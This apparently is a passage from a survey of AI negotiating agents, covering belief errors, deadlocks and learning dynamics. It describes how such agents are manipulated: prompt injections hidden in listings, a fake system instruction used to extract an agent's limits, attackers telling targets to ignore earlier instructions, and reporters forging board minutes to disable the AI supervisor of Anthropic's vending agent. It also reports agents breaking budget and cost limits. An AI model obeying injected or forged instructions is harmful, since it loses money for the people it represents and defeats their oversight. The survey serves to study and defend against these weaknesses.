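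Stronger reasoning models bargain better, but on TERMS-Bench their reading of the counterpart improved much less. The frontier models earned roughly three times as much of the surplus as GPT-4o-mini, yet GPT-5.5 had only a slightly lower belief error than GPT-5.4, and Claude Opus 4.7 did no better than Claude Opus 4.6. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, the three models that reasoned at length before replying were about as credulous as the two that did not, though they came from different companies, so reasoning was not the only difference. Both papers tested models available by the spring of 2026, and later ones may do better.

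Better reasoning would help a model avoid some of these errors, because it could recognize that a waiting buyer needs a true answer or that 24,000 francs is a lot to spend without asking. But the words "final offer" alone don't reveal how often flexible sellers now use them, so a model that relies on the rates from its training will still arrive at 80%, even if its reasoning is flawless.

The agent could learn the new rates from experience, but only if it sometimes refuses a "final offer". Each time it accepts one, the talks end and it never finds out whether the seller would have come down, so its record contains no evidence against its outdated estimate. To test that estimate, it would have to insist on $48, which the estimate values at $2.40, compared with $4 for accepting. An agent that maximises its expected gain in each negotiation will therefore not run the test, and it will go on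 overpaying.

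## Inputs designed to exploit the agent

A seller who notices that an agent accepts every "final offer" can start using the phrase on purpose, which makes her bluff an adversarial input.

Sellers can push a price up by hard bargaining, deception or prompt injection. A hard bargainer opens with a high price, concedes slowly and threatens to leave. She can do this without lying, and the buyer's agent still has all the facts it needs to refuse. Deception gives the agent a false belief, for example that a law sets a minimum price for chairs. Prompt injection targets the agent's instructions, using text disguised as an order from the buyer, the marketplace or the software that runs the agent. It can work because a language model receives its own instructions and the seller's messages in one stream of text. Developers mark which is which and train the model to treat them differently, but training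 doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Judging an attack by its result

Many messages fit more than one of these descriptions. A seller who writes that the marketplace rejects bids below $65 is lying about a fact. If she formats the same lie as an official notice, it also works as an order. A filter that searches for typical injection phrases might block the notice but miss the plain lie, although both can lead the agent to pay $65.

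It therefore makes more sense to look at how a message affects the outcome. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) count any way of interacting that reliably pushes an agent towards worse payoffs as a successful adversary, even if it looks nothing like a conventional attack. A program can check this from the logged offers alone.

The literal definition also covers an honest seller who bargains well. The clearest sign of exploitation is therefore a deal that leaves the agent worse off than no deal, because an agent can always walk away from honest pressure.

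Some attacks make the agent overpay without exceeding its limit. A developer can detect these by replaying the negotiation many times with and without the suspicious message. If the agent pays an average of $52 per chair without the message and $59 with it, the message costs the buyer $7 per chair. The message's wording still helps the developer choose a fix, since an agent that believed a false claim needs a different fix from one that obeyed an order, but it is a poor guide to whether anyone exploited the agent.

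### Manipulated listings in a simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known test of hand-written manipulation. The researchers built a simulated market at Microsoft in which language models act for both customers and businesses. The attackers are simulated restaurants and building contractors. The larger version of the market has 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. A customer's agent receives a request, such as a certain dish at a place with outdoor seating. It searches the listings, writes to businesses, receives priced proposals and pays for one of them.

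The customer's gain is *U* = *V* × *F* − *P*, where *P* is the price and *F* is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. *V* is the value of a satisfied request, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the items. If the dish costs $11 on average, a customer whose agent pays $11 to a suitable restaurant gains $22 − $11 = $11. If the agent pays $11 to a restaurant without the required outdoor seating, the customer loses $11. An attack that sends the payment to an unsuitable business therefore leaves the customer with a loss, even at a normal price.

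The researchers hid the manipulations in the descriptions that businesses post about themselves. Some were old marketing tricks aimed at human weaknesses, namely false awards and certificates, made-up claims of many happy customers, and scare stories about competitors' hygiene. Two others were prompt injections. The basic one posed as an instruction to always choose the business, and the stronger one posed as an emergency warning that accused competitors and told agents to avoid them. Honest descriptions served as the control.

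Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by these manipulations. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted in most conditions, and manipulative businesses typically received less than one payment out of a possible three, though the stronger injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and the small Qwen3-4B did much worse, with injections often redirecting all of their payments to the manipulative business. False credentials and invented popularity also worked on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B.

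A model can have few redirected payments even if it did not resist manipulation. Qwen3-14B paid few manipulative businesses, but it paid few businesses of any kind, because it often stopped before completing a purchase.

The most general weakness in this market could be exploited without a false statement. Every model favoured the first proposal it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time, and most models almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10- to 30-fold. This habit is harmless when all the proposals are equally good, but a business that knows about it can answer within a second, charge more than its rivals and still get the order. A filter for suspicious wording wouldn't catch this, because the message doesn't need any.

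### Absurd reasons for a low price

The stronger models might have resisted only because the researchers had tried familiar attacks. Huang, Payne and colleagues, several of them from the same Microsoft team, followed up on this possibility in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*. They first asked language models to invent negotiating tricks and got conventional ones, such as extreme opening prices, planned concessions and appeals to authority. To get stranger ideas, they had the model base its tactics on Wikipedia articles, one at a time, on topics as remote from haggling as neural networks and Aboriginal Australian history. They generated about 12 tactics from each of 2,500 articles, or roughly 30,000 in all.

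These tactics sound silly to a person. Some buyers invented an international treaty that capped the price, which exploits a model's readiness to obey rules. Others made up a climate emergency that would soon make the goods worthless, or claimed that a mathematical fault in their payment system kept them from paying more.

In the test market, a seller had ten coffee beans that it valued at $4 each, and a buyer with $30 valued them at $8 each. They had five turns to negotiate, and any price from $4 to $8 per bean was acceptable to both. If the seller sold all ten beans for $3 each, it would lose $10, because it would receive $30 for beans it valued at $40.

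Two copies of GPT-5 bargained 1,000 times without added tactics and never made a losing deal. The researchers then gave the GPT-5 buyer tactics from the pool. Against this buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash made a losing deal as the seller in 0.2% of negotiations, GPT-5 in 0.5% and Qwen3-4B in 17.1%.

These averages probably understate the danger from a determined buyer, who would reuse a tactic that worked instead of continuing to draw tactics at random. His success rate would then depend on how often that tactic works, which can't be determined from the average over the whole pool.

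Huang and colleagues hypothesize that the tactics worked because claims too silly to fool a person seldom appear in training. Text written by people mostly describes tricks that work on people, the human ratings used in training reflect what people regard as a threat, and human testers try the attacks they can imagine. When a model encounters a silly claim, they suggest, it has no learned response, and its general helpfulness leads it to engage with the story.

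Some of their observations fit this account. When sellers met a familiar tactic, they held their price, named the tactic in their reasoning or made a counter-offer without conceding. The strange tactics also made conversations more varied, lowering the score on a measure of repeated phrasing from 0.85 to 0.47.

But the experiment did not isolate strangeness as the cause. A story about a broken payment system also contains an ordinary false claim, that the buyer cannot pay more than $3, and a model might concede because of that claim rather than the story's oddness. Even a seller that believed the claim should have refused, since selling a $4 bean for $3 is a loss whatever the buyer can pay. A test of the hypothesis would keep the claim and the price the same and change only how odd the story is. Huang and colleagues also write that a person would dismiss these tactics in a sentence, but they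 report no trial with people.

### An opponent that learns only from its profit

Huang and colleagues generated their tactics in advance and didn't adapt them to a particular seller, as a motivated counterpart would. Wang and colleagues model such a counterpart with what they call profit-driven red teaming. Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Usually somebody has to decide what counts as an attack, but here the opponent is guided only by how much money it makes.

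The attacker is GPT-5.2 with a prompt that tells it how to bargain against the agent under test, called the target. Only this prompt changes during the search. In each round, the software writes three variants of every prompt in a small pool. It scores each variant by its average profit over several games against the target, then keeps the four best for the next round. After five rounds, the attacker uses the most profitable prompt.

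The search looks for the attacker policy φ that maximises E[*s*(φ, π)], where π is the fixed target, *s* is the attacker's profit in one game and E is the average over games. No model checks the transcripts for deceptive messages. If the pool has four prompts from the start, the search covers about 60 variants (four prompts, three variants each, five rounds), which is little effort for someone who stands to make money.

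In one test game, a form of ultimatum bargaining, two players have up to ten turns to agree on how to split 100 points, and each has a cost of 30. An agreement therefore leaves a surplus of 40 points, or 20 each if they split it evenly. Without an agreement, both get zero. An attacker can earn more than 40 only if the target ends up below zero. For example, an attacker who takes 95 points earns 65, while the target receives 5 and, after its cost of 30, loses 25.

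The table gives average surpluses over 20 games per condition. The last column shows the target's result with a defence that Wang and colleagues built from the attacks.

| Target | Attacker before search | Attacker after search | Target under attack | Target with added rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.50 | 65.00 | −25.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.00 | 64.45 | −24.45 | 5.00 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.50 | 57.85 | −17.85 | 1.55 |
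| GLM-4.6 | 22.00 | 55.25 | −15.25 | 4.10 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | −2.40 | 5.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | −13.10 | 9.30 |

Before the search, every target got close to an even split, so a developer who stopped testing there would have found nothing wrong. After the search, all six lost points on average, although each could have scored zero by refusing. GPT-OSS-120B lost the most, and its average matches the 95-to-5 split.

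GPT-5.2 seems to have limited the attacker's profit best, to an average of 39.10 points, just below 40, but it lost an average of 13.10 points itself. An agreement adds 40 points to the two players' total, and a breakdown adds nothing. The two averages add up to 26, which fits 13 agreements in 20 games. GPT-5.2 therefore refused about a third of the time and lost about 20 points per agreement. Kimi-K2 let the attacker earn slightly more but lost far less itself. A single summary number can hide this difference, as a deal rate can.

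In another game, which resembles the chair sale, the seller's cost is 40 and the buyer values the goods at 80. The attacker played the buyer, and against five of the six sellers it earned more on average than the whole surplus of 40. It earned 60.26 from GPT-OSS-120B, which implies an average price of about 20 or less for goods that cost the seller 40. From the sixth seller, GPT-5.2, it earned 36.75.

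The successful attackers exploited several weaknesses. Some made false claims about how the game calculated scores, so that a tiny share looked generous to a target unsure of the rules. Others posed as officials who restricted which bids were allowed, relying on the target's deference to authority. Still others told the target it was taking a test in which long haggling counted against it. In a game about funding a shared project, attackers warned that late contributions might get lost, which made the target pay first and most. The search also kept ordinary methods such as deadlines, low opening bids and direct questions about the lowest acceptable price.

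Wang and colleagues stress that the attacker did not mainly rely on prompt injection, but their examples make this hard to judge. In several messages that they classify as impersonated authority, threats or default options, the attacker also tells the target to ignore its earlier instructions, which many security researchers would call injection. Careful readers could classify the same transcripts differently while agreeing that the target lost 25 points.

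These results also limit how much Huang and colleagues' hypothesis can explain. Models in the coffee bean market resisted appeals to authority, but false authority was among the methods that succeeded here. The comparison is loose because the experiments used different games and models. Still, even a familiar kind of trick can apparently succeed once someone has adapted it to a particular target.

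### Rules distilled from the attacks

Wang and colleagues then used the attacks to improve the targets. They collected the bargaining games in which a target had lost points, then had the target model summarise its recurring mistakes as a short list of rules. They added this list to the target's prompt and left the model itself unchanged. As the table shows, all six targets returned to a positive average in the ultimatum game. GPT-5.2 improved from −13.10 to 9.30, still less than half of the 20 points that an even split would bring.

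A repair that takes little effort and turns large losses into small gains is useful. But the main test used the same attacker that had produced the examples, so the targets had already been warned about the tricks they faced. The result could come from a rule such as "never accept less than your cost, whatever the other side says about the scoring", which would stop any attack that aims at a losing deal. It could also come from a narrower rule such as "ignore claims that the shares are reversed", which would stop only one trick, and the next search would find another.

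Researchers can tell these apart by running the search again against the improved targets. Wang and colleagues report preliminary evidence that the rules held up in most settings, but that a minority of cases needed further rounds of attack and repair. They give no figures. Whether more rounds could ever produce an agent that nobody can exploit is a larger question.

Huang and colleagues object to rules that a developer writes from intuition because few people would think to prohibit a fictitious coffee treaty. Rules learned by searching for attacks have an advantage here because they don't depend on anyone's imagination, but they can only draw on attacks that the search has found.

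### Attacks that obtain the limit

An attacker can take most of the surplus without pushing the other side into a losing deal. For example, Inject+Voss, an entrant in an MIT tournament, got opposing agents to reveal their private positions. For the tournament, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, had people write prompts for agents that then negotiated with each other in a round robin. The scenarios included a chair sale, a lease and a job offer. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so differences in the results came from the prompts. The competition grew to over 180,000 negotiations, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

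The agent Inject+Voss disguised a message to its counterpart as a system instruction. In it, the agent asked for all the counterpart's planned offers, from first to last, and promised that Inject+Voss would not see the answer. This exploits a model's willingness to share information with what it believes is its operator. If the counterpart later offered less than it had revealed, Inject+Voss used a technique from the negotiation author Chris Voss, asking how it was supposed to accept that.

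If the buyer's agent in the chair sale reveals that its final offer will be $60, the seller has reason to refuse $52 and wait. The buyer then pays up to $8 more but stays within her limit, so counting only the deals above her limit would not detect the loss.

In *How I Negotiated My Way To Being ‘Most Valuable’*, Pungas writes that the trick won his agent, Inject+Voss, first place for most value claimed. He also writes that simpler methods, such as asking an agent to repeat its offers or slowly proposing worse terms, often revealed its limits. Pungas works for Pactum, which benefits if customers distrust plain language models, but the organisers' account confirms that Inject+Voss did very well on value claimed.

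The organisers also had each agent rate the negotiation afterwards, and Inject+Voss ranked near the bottom on its counterparts' ratings. This hurt its overall placing, because the ranking combined those ratings with value claimed. In a real market, such ratings would matter only if the counterpart could refuse to deal with the agent again, but every negotiation in the tournament was a single encounter.

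Agents instructed to win by ruthless tactics often claimed little value, because their counterparts walked away without a deal. Walking away is a good defence against open pressure, but it helps much less against prompt injection, since an agent that has just revealed its final offer may not detect that anything has gone wrong.

A prompt may be able to protect private information to some degree. The agent that earned the most points in the lease and job negotiations prepared for each one in detail, and its prompt included safeguards to keep this reasoning from the counterpart, but the preparation may have helped more than the secrecy. Vaccaro and colleagues did not systematically test injections or defences, and they used a single model that had come last on TERMS-Bench. The tournament is good evidence that an injection can extract an agent's limit, but it provides little evidence of how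 often this would work on a stronger model.

### A vending machine in a newsroom

Outside the laboratory, attackers can also be people with time to spare. Anthropic let a modified version of its Claude model, named Claudius, run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Claudius lost money and that employees goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. In mid-November 2025, the company offered a newer version to The Wall Street Journal, according to the newspaper's own account, republished by To Vima. Claudius ordered the stock, set the prices and answered requests in the newsroom's chat system. It started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 on a single purchase, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*.

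The Journal's staff soon found arguments that worked. Rob Barry, the Journal's director of data journalism, made up a company rule, told Claudius that it was violating the rule, and demanded that it stop charging. All prices fell to zero, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *AI vending machine gets tested* (2025). Reporters also got the agent to buy a PlayStation for "marketing purposes".

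A second AI agent acted as chief executive and supervised Claudius, and the reporters attacked this safeguard too. One of them presented a forged company document and invented board minutes, which suspended the supervisor's authority to approve decisions and halted all sales for profit. Huang and colleagues cite the trial as a real case of whimsical manipulation and write that the agent went along with such claims and accepted deals at a loss. The business was bankrupt after three weeks.

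Barry's demand is another case where the wording of a message settles little. He wrote under his own name and did not imitate a system message. But his claim about the rule was deceptive, and he had no authority to tell the agent to stop charging. Claudius accepted the claim and followed the instruction, so it lost money on every snack it gave away. The $80 ceiling could not prevent this because it applied only to what Claudius bought.

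The trial is a vivid example but not rigorous evidence. Nobody reports how many attempts failed, and the reporters knew they were testing a machine and would not ruin anyone's livelihood. But their method resembled the automated search in an important way, because many people tried different stories on the same agent and could copy whatever worked for others.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that Anthropic's own shop became profitable in its second phase and that its weeks of negative margins had largely ended. That phase used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Sonnet 4.5 had also resisted almost every manipulation in Magentic Marketplace. Better models may well have helped, but Anthropic also rebuilt the software around the agent and opened shops in New York and London. We therefore can't tell from the profit alone whether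 Claudius had become harder to fool or its customers had stopped trying.

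## Negotiations and learning that do not converge

Negotiations can fail even when nobody attacks or misleads the agents. If a buyer's agent and a seller's agent both bargain cautiously, they may never agree on a price, even when one exists that suits both. They may repeat their positions until time runs out, or one may leave even though a slightly better offer would have closed the deal. Training can also fail to converge, with two models practising against each other but never settling on a way of negotiating.

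When no price suits both sides, an agent is right to leave, and the only mistake it can make is taking too long to do so, such as 30 rounds instead of three.

Some delay is useful, though, because it can reveal how firm a party is. Suppose that each day of waiting costs a buyer a tenth of what she stands to gain, and the seller asks $50. A buyer with a limit of $60 loses $1 a day by holding out, while a buyer with a limit of $52 loses only 20 cents. Anyone can claim to be short of money, but holding out costs less for a buyer with a low limit, so a refusal gives the seller some evidence that her limit is low.

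### Two cautious rules that never meet

Suppose the buyer's limit is $60 and the seller's is $40, as before. The buyer's agent opens at $30 and the seller's at $70. The buyer's agent then raises its bid by $8, and after that each agent concedes half of what the other just conceded.

| Who moves | Concession | Buyer's bid | Seller's price | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening offers | – | $30.00 | $70.00 | $40.00 |
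| Buyer | $8.00 | $38.00 | $70.00 | $32.00 |
| Seller | $4.00 | $38.00 | $66.00 | $28.00 |
| Buyer | $2.00 | $40.00 | $66.00 | $26.00 |
| Seller | $1.00 | $40.00 | $65.00 | $25.00 |
| Buyer | $0.50 | $40.50 | $65.00 | $24.50 |
| Seller | $0.25 | $40.50 | $64.75 | $24.25 |

The concessions add up to 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + …, which approaches $16 however long the agents talk, so the gap never falls below $24. In general, if the first concession is *c* and each later one is a fraction *r* of the one before, total movement approaches *c*/(1 − *r*). With a first concession of $8, the agents can close a $40 gap only if *r* is above 0.8. If *r* is 0.9, the seventh concession closes it.

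The seller's price stays above $64, so the buyer's agent can't accept it. In the last round, the seller's agent could accept $40.50 and gain 50 cents instead of nothing. If it accepts only bids that match its own price, the deal fails and the two sides lose $20 between them.

Each rule works well against a partner that concedes a fixed amount every turn. If the seller's agent instead lowers its price by $5 every turn, the buyer's agent reaches a bid of $48, which the seller accepts. If the buyer's agent raises its bid by $5 every turn, the cautious seller gets $57.50. A developer who tested either rule against such a partner would see good prices and no missed deals, and reinforcement learning against that partner would reward the rule's small concessions.

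Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, credit Faratin, Sierra and Jennings with introducing formulas in 1998 that calculate a negotiator's next offer from the deadline and the counterpart's behaviour. Language models don't usually follow such a formula, but they can stall in similar ways. *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (2026) describes "polite loops", in which an agent sends a fluent, relevant message, the counterpart rejects it, and the agent tries the same approach in new words. The paper also proposes an automatic deadlock detector.

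Agents may keep changing their offers without getting closer to agreement. In *Sharing the Road* (2026), language models bargain on behalf of autonomous and human-driven vehicles, and they can agree only if their claims add up to no more than the whole. In one successful negotiation, the claims added up to 1.10 in the first round, 1.05 in the second and 1.00 in the third. In another, both agents kept adjusting their claims and giving reasons, but their adjustments worked against each other and the total stayed above 1.00. The software then imposed a fallback division.

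Changing the procedure can remove a deadlock without changing the model. *DPBench* (2026) tests agents that compete for shared resources at the same time, a coordination problem rather than a price negotiation. Under the default procedure, agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash deadlocked about 90% of the time. One round of messages before they acted made no measurable difference, but three rounds brought deadlocks close to zero.

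Albayaydh and Zhao point out that Google's Agent2Agent protocol specifies how commercial agents find and message each other but doesn't guarantee that their negotiations will converge. In the researchers' trials, two models reached agreement in about 97% and 93% of free-form negotiations, and both reached 100% when they had to follow a structured exchange of offers. With 30 trials per condition, the gap was one negotiation for the first model and two for the second. An earlier count showed a much larger gap because the software that read the transcripts missed some agreements.

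### Haggling too long or too little

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for such failures in simulated shopping in *The Automated but Risky Game*. The losses to stronger agents that Stanford HAI reported also come from this study. Nine language models, each acting as both buyer and seller, negotiated with one another and with copies of themselves over 50 products drawn from a collection of 100 cars, electronic devices and properties. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated.

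The buyer's agent had one of five budgets. For a Toyota Camry with a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated cost of $21,596, these would be $32,394, $26,995, $24,296, $21,596 and $17,277. The lowest budget is below the seller's cost, so the agents should not reach a deal. The prompts told buyers never to exceed the budget and sellers never to go below cost. GPT-4o classified each exchange by whether the buyer accepted, refused or continued negotiating, and the software stopped the talks after 30 rounds.

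Zhu and colleagues counted a deadlock whenever the agents reached that limit without an agreement or an explicit refusal. In the transcripts, some buyers kept asking for discounts after the seller had stated its lowest price. Weaker models with low budgets did this most, especially Qwen2.5-7B. At the lowest budget no deal was possible, so these buyers should have left sooner. Their delay wasted computing time but lost no surplus.

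Some agents agreed to deals that their instructions forbade. The table shows the share of negotiations in which each model broke its limit as a buyer or seller.

| Model | Bought above budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
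| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

Buyers exceeded their budgets only at the three budget levels below the retail price, where Qwen2.5-7B's overspending rate must have averaged nearly 20%. The risk for people with little money to spend is therefore higher than the overall rates.

Buyers with generous budgets tended to stop haggling too early, often accepting the first price below their budget. The average discount varied by almost nine percentage points between budget levels. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a larger budget weakens an agent's bargaining, but part of the difference comes from the experiment's design. A buyer who keeps to the middle budget for the Camry needs a discount of at least 10% to get any deal, while a buyer with the full retail price needs none. Some buyers with the highest budget paid more than the retail price,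 which is clearer evidence for the conclusion. They had typically told the seller their budget when asked, and the seller then based its price on that figure.

Sellers could also hold out for too much. GPT-4o-mini made the highest average profit margin on the deals it closed, but it closed too few to earn a high total profit. GPT-4.1 balanced margin and number of deals better, and earned 13.3 times the total profit of GPT-3.5, the least profitable seller.

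Across six of the models, better bargainers scored lower on an index that combined deadlocks, overspending, sales below cost and payments above retail. The correlation was −0.67, which could easily arise by chance with so few models. All the models also date from 2025 or earlier. The frontier models in TERMS-Bench, the benchmark with simulated counterparts, closed at least 95% of the possible deals, so deadlocks may now be rare among strong models when a deal is possible.

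### What an agreement rate of 98.9% leaves out

Even when nearly all talks succeed, the agents may take too long. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, measured this delay in a simulated supply chain. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and the buyer can resell it for $60. They negotiate a quantity and a total payment. The buyer knows whether to expect demand of around 80 units or around 40, while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. The agents alternate offers, with messages, for at most ten rounds. In the main experiment, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each bargained against a copy of itself, in 2,160 negotiations overall.

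Liang and Xu compared the models with a Bayesian benchmark, in which both sides choose the best strategy given their beliefs and update those beliefs by Bayes' rule. If the buyer makes the first offer, the quantity it asks for reveals its demand and the two agree in round one. If the seller goes first, a high-demand buyer accepts at once, while a low-demand buyer makes a counter-offer that the seller accepts in round two. This delay is useful because the seller learns from it that demand is low. Talks therefore last an average of 1.5 rounds when the seller opens and 1.25 rounds across both kinds of opening.

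| | Language models | Bayesian benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in agreement | 98.9% | 100% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Share of possible value, ignoring delay | 95.4% | 100% |
| Share of possible value after the cost of delay | 66.2% | 96.4% |

Delay reduces the value of a gain through a discount factor δ, which was 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4 depending on the party and the condition. A gain of π agreed in round τ is worth δ^(τ−1) × π. An $8 gain for the chair buyer in round three is therefore worth 0.9² × $8 = $6.48 to a patient buyer and 0.4² × $8 = $1.28 to a very impatient one. The agreement rate counts this deal the same as it would in round one.

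The 24 negotiations that ended without agreement reduced the value achieved by about 1.1 percentage points of the possible total, and delay reduced it by about 29. A manager who looked only at the agreement rate would miss the loss from delay. About 6.5% of the deals left one side with a loss. Almost all of these involved GPT-4o-mini or Qwen2.5-14B, the two models without a reasoning mode, and the three flagship models made none.

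Delay also changes which model looks best. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, captured 98.7% of the possible value before the penalty for delay, the same as Google's older Gemini-2.5-Flash. But Qwen3-Max took 3.75 rounds on average, while Gemini-2.5-Flash took 2.45. After the penalty, Qwen3-Max had 50.8% left, the lowest share of all nine models, and Gemini-2.5-Flash had 79.3%, the highest.

Liang and Xu attribute the extra rounds to rules of thumb. Sellers who made the first offer proposed 60.5 units on average, close to the midpoint between high and low demand, when they should have made an offer that separated the two kinds of buyer. But this can't be the whole explanation, because buyers who went first did reveal their demand, asking for an average of 77.8 units when it was high and 41.6 when it was low, and those talks took just as long.

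Some of the delay helped one side. When GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, it held out 0.43 rounds longer than GPT-5-mini did with the roles reversed and made an average profit of $931 instead of $680. A firm might want its agent to hold out like this, even though delay reduces what the two sides can share.

Liang and Xu call the discounting a stress test, so the 66.2% is not an estimate of what firms lose. A round between two models takes seconds and may cost almost nothing, but delay is expensive if a manager has to approve each offer or the price of the goods changes every hour. When the researchers removed discounting from the instructions and the payoffs, the talks lengthened from 3.39 to 4.02 rounds, while the share of value before delay costs stayed about the same. The models had apparently responded to the cost of delay, though not nearly enough to match the benchmark.

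### Learning agents that chase each other

The agents discussed so far kept their policies fixed during negotiations. If two agents learn from each other, each one's progress changes the problem the other has to solve.

In rock-paper-scissors, two learning agents can cycle through the moves without converging. Suppose a win is worth 1 point and a loss −1, and Ann's agent plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. Ben's agent then earns 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 points per game by playing paper, 0 by playing rock and −0.1 by playing scissors, so learning moves it towards paper. Once it plays mostly paper, Ann's agent does better with scissors. Ben's then moves to rock, Ann's to paper, Ben's to scissors and Ann's back to rock, the move it favoured at the start.

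Each change improved an agent's results against its current opponent. A developer who tested each new version against the opponent it had trained on would see steady progress, even though the agents were cycling through the same strategies. The cycle could stop only if each agent played all three moves equally often. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

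A similar cycle can arise over the phrase "final offer". While buyers believe it, sellers who could go lower gain by using it. As more of them do, buyers learn to insist on a lower price. If sellers lose time or sales when a bluff fails, those who were bluffing learn to stop. The phrase then becomes informative again, and buyers learn to believe it. If a developer stops training a buyer's agent and releases it while sellers are honest, the agent will be too trusting when bluffing returns.

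### The limits of learning from one's own payoffs

A better learning rule might avoid the cycle. But Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that no rule in a large class can guarantee convergence in every game. They call a process uncoupled if the way each player adjusts depends on everyone's current strategies and that player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. In symbols, player *i*'s strategy changes according to

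d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *F*ᵢ(*x*; *u*ᵢ)

where *x* is the current strategies of all players and *u*ᵢ is player *i*'s payoff function. Negotiators are usually in this position, since they can see the other side's offers but not its limit.

The theorem covers deterministic rules that work in continuous time, change smoothly and react only to current play. It also requires play to return to the equilibrium after any small disturbance, at a rate that doesn't vanish near it. Hart and Mas-Colell constructed families of games in which each game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, and proved that no uncoupled rule of this kind converges in every game of a family. The proof assumes nothing about whether players try to raise their payoffs, so convergence can fail even if they are neither irrational nor greedy.

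One of the families has three players with two moves each. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In the basic version, the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose each move half the time. The proof changes player 3's payoffs slightly, which shifts player 1's equilibrium strategy to, say, 52% while the other two stay at 50%. A rule that converges in the new game must stop changing player 1's strategy at the new equilibrium.

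But player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, and an uncoupled rule cannot respond to anyone else's. So if player 1 is at 52% in the basic game while the others are at 50%, the rule must leave it there too, although that is no longer the equilibrium. The same is true of every player, so none corrects its own small deviations. The diagonal of the matrix that describes movement near the equilibrium is therefore zero. This means its eigenvalues, which show whether disturbances grow or shrink, add up to zero and can't all have negative real parts, as convergence requires. Hart and Mas-Colell obtained the same result in another example, with two players who choose from a continuous range of strategies.

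The theorem allows some uncoupled rules to stay close to a Nash equilibrium most of the time, although they keep leaving it. Others reach a correlated equilibrium, in which players coordinate through a shared signal, as drivers do at a traffic light. In two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, some uncoupled rules always converge, because each player can work out the other's payoffs from their own. Rock-paper-scissors is such a game, so the agents cycled because of the particular way they learned. Haggling over the chair is zero-sum only if a deal is certain, because both sides lose if the talks fail.

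Real training also breaks some of the theorem's conditions, since reinforcement learning proceeds in separate steps and involves chance. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, showed that randomness and a little memory can restore convergence. In one of their rules, a player repeats its move if no player changed its move between the last two periods and its own move was a best reply to the others' moves. Otherwise it picks a move at random. If the game has an equilibrium in which no player randomises, the players eventually reach one and stay there.

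This trial-and-error search can take very long. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that, in the worst case, the number of rounds any uncoupled process needs to get near an equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of players. With two players, it grows at least as a power of the number of strategies, and a negotiator has an enormous number of ways to answer each message. Learning rules that anticipate the opponent's next change don't solve the problem in general. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) describes one that can reach equilibrium in one game but not in another built from the same payoff tables.

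So the theorem means that a developer can't assume two trained negotiators will converge just because each keeps improving its own payoffs, and has to check whether they did. It doesn't prove that they will cycle.

### Averaging over old versions and opponents

One reply is that the agents don't need to settle on one strategy if their average behaviour is good. In the rock-paper-scissors cycle, an agent that spends equal time on each move has an equilibrium strategy on average, even though it is predictable at any moment. A developer could save versions from the whole cycle and pick one at random before each game. An opponent that didn't know which version it faced would have nothing to exploit.

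This works less reliably outside zero-sum games. Hart and Mas-Colell cite results, beginning with Lloyd Shapley's in 1964, on learning rules that fail to converge in some games. One is fictitious play, in which each player responds to the average of the other's past moves. Their 2006 paper also shows that long-run averages can approach an equilibrium while behaviour in individual periods does not. A buyer who needs one chair meets a single version of the seller's agent, so she doesn't benefit if last month's version offered better terms. In longer talks, her agent might work out which version it faces, but a seller might also work out which version of her agent it is dealing with.

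Training against many opponents at once can also weaken the cycle. An agent that practises against equal numbers of rock, paper and scissors players gains nothing by specialising in one move. Similarly, a buyer's agent that meets both honest and bluffing sellers has less to gain from swinging between believing everyone and believing no one.

But someone has to choose the training opponents and how often each appears. An agent trained on one mix of honest and bluffing sellers can still misread "final offer" in a market with a different mix.

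## Anomalous behaviour outside the training distribution

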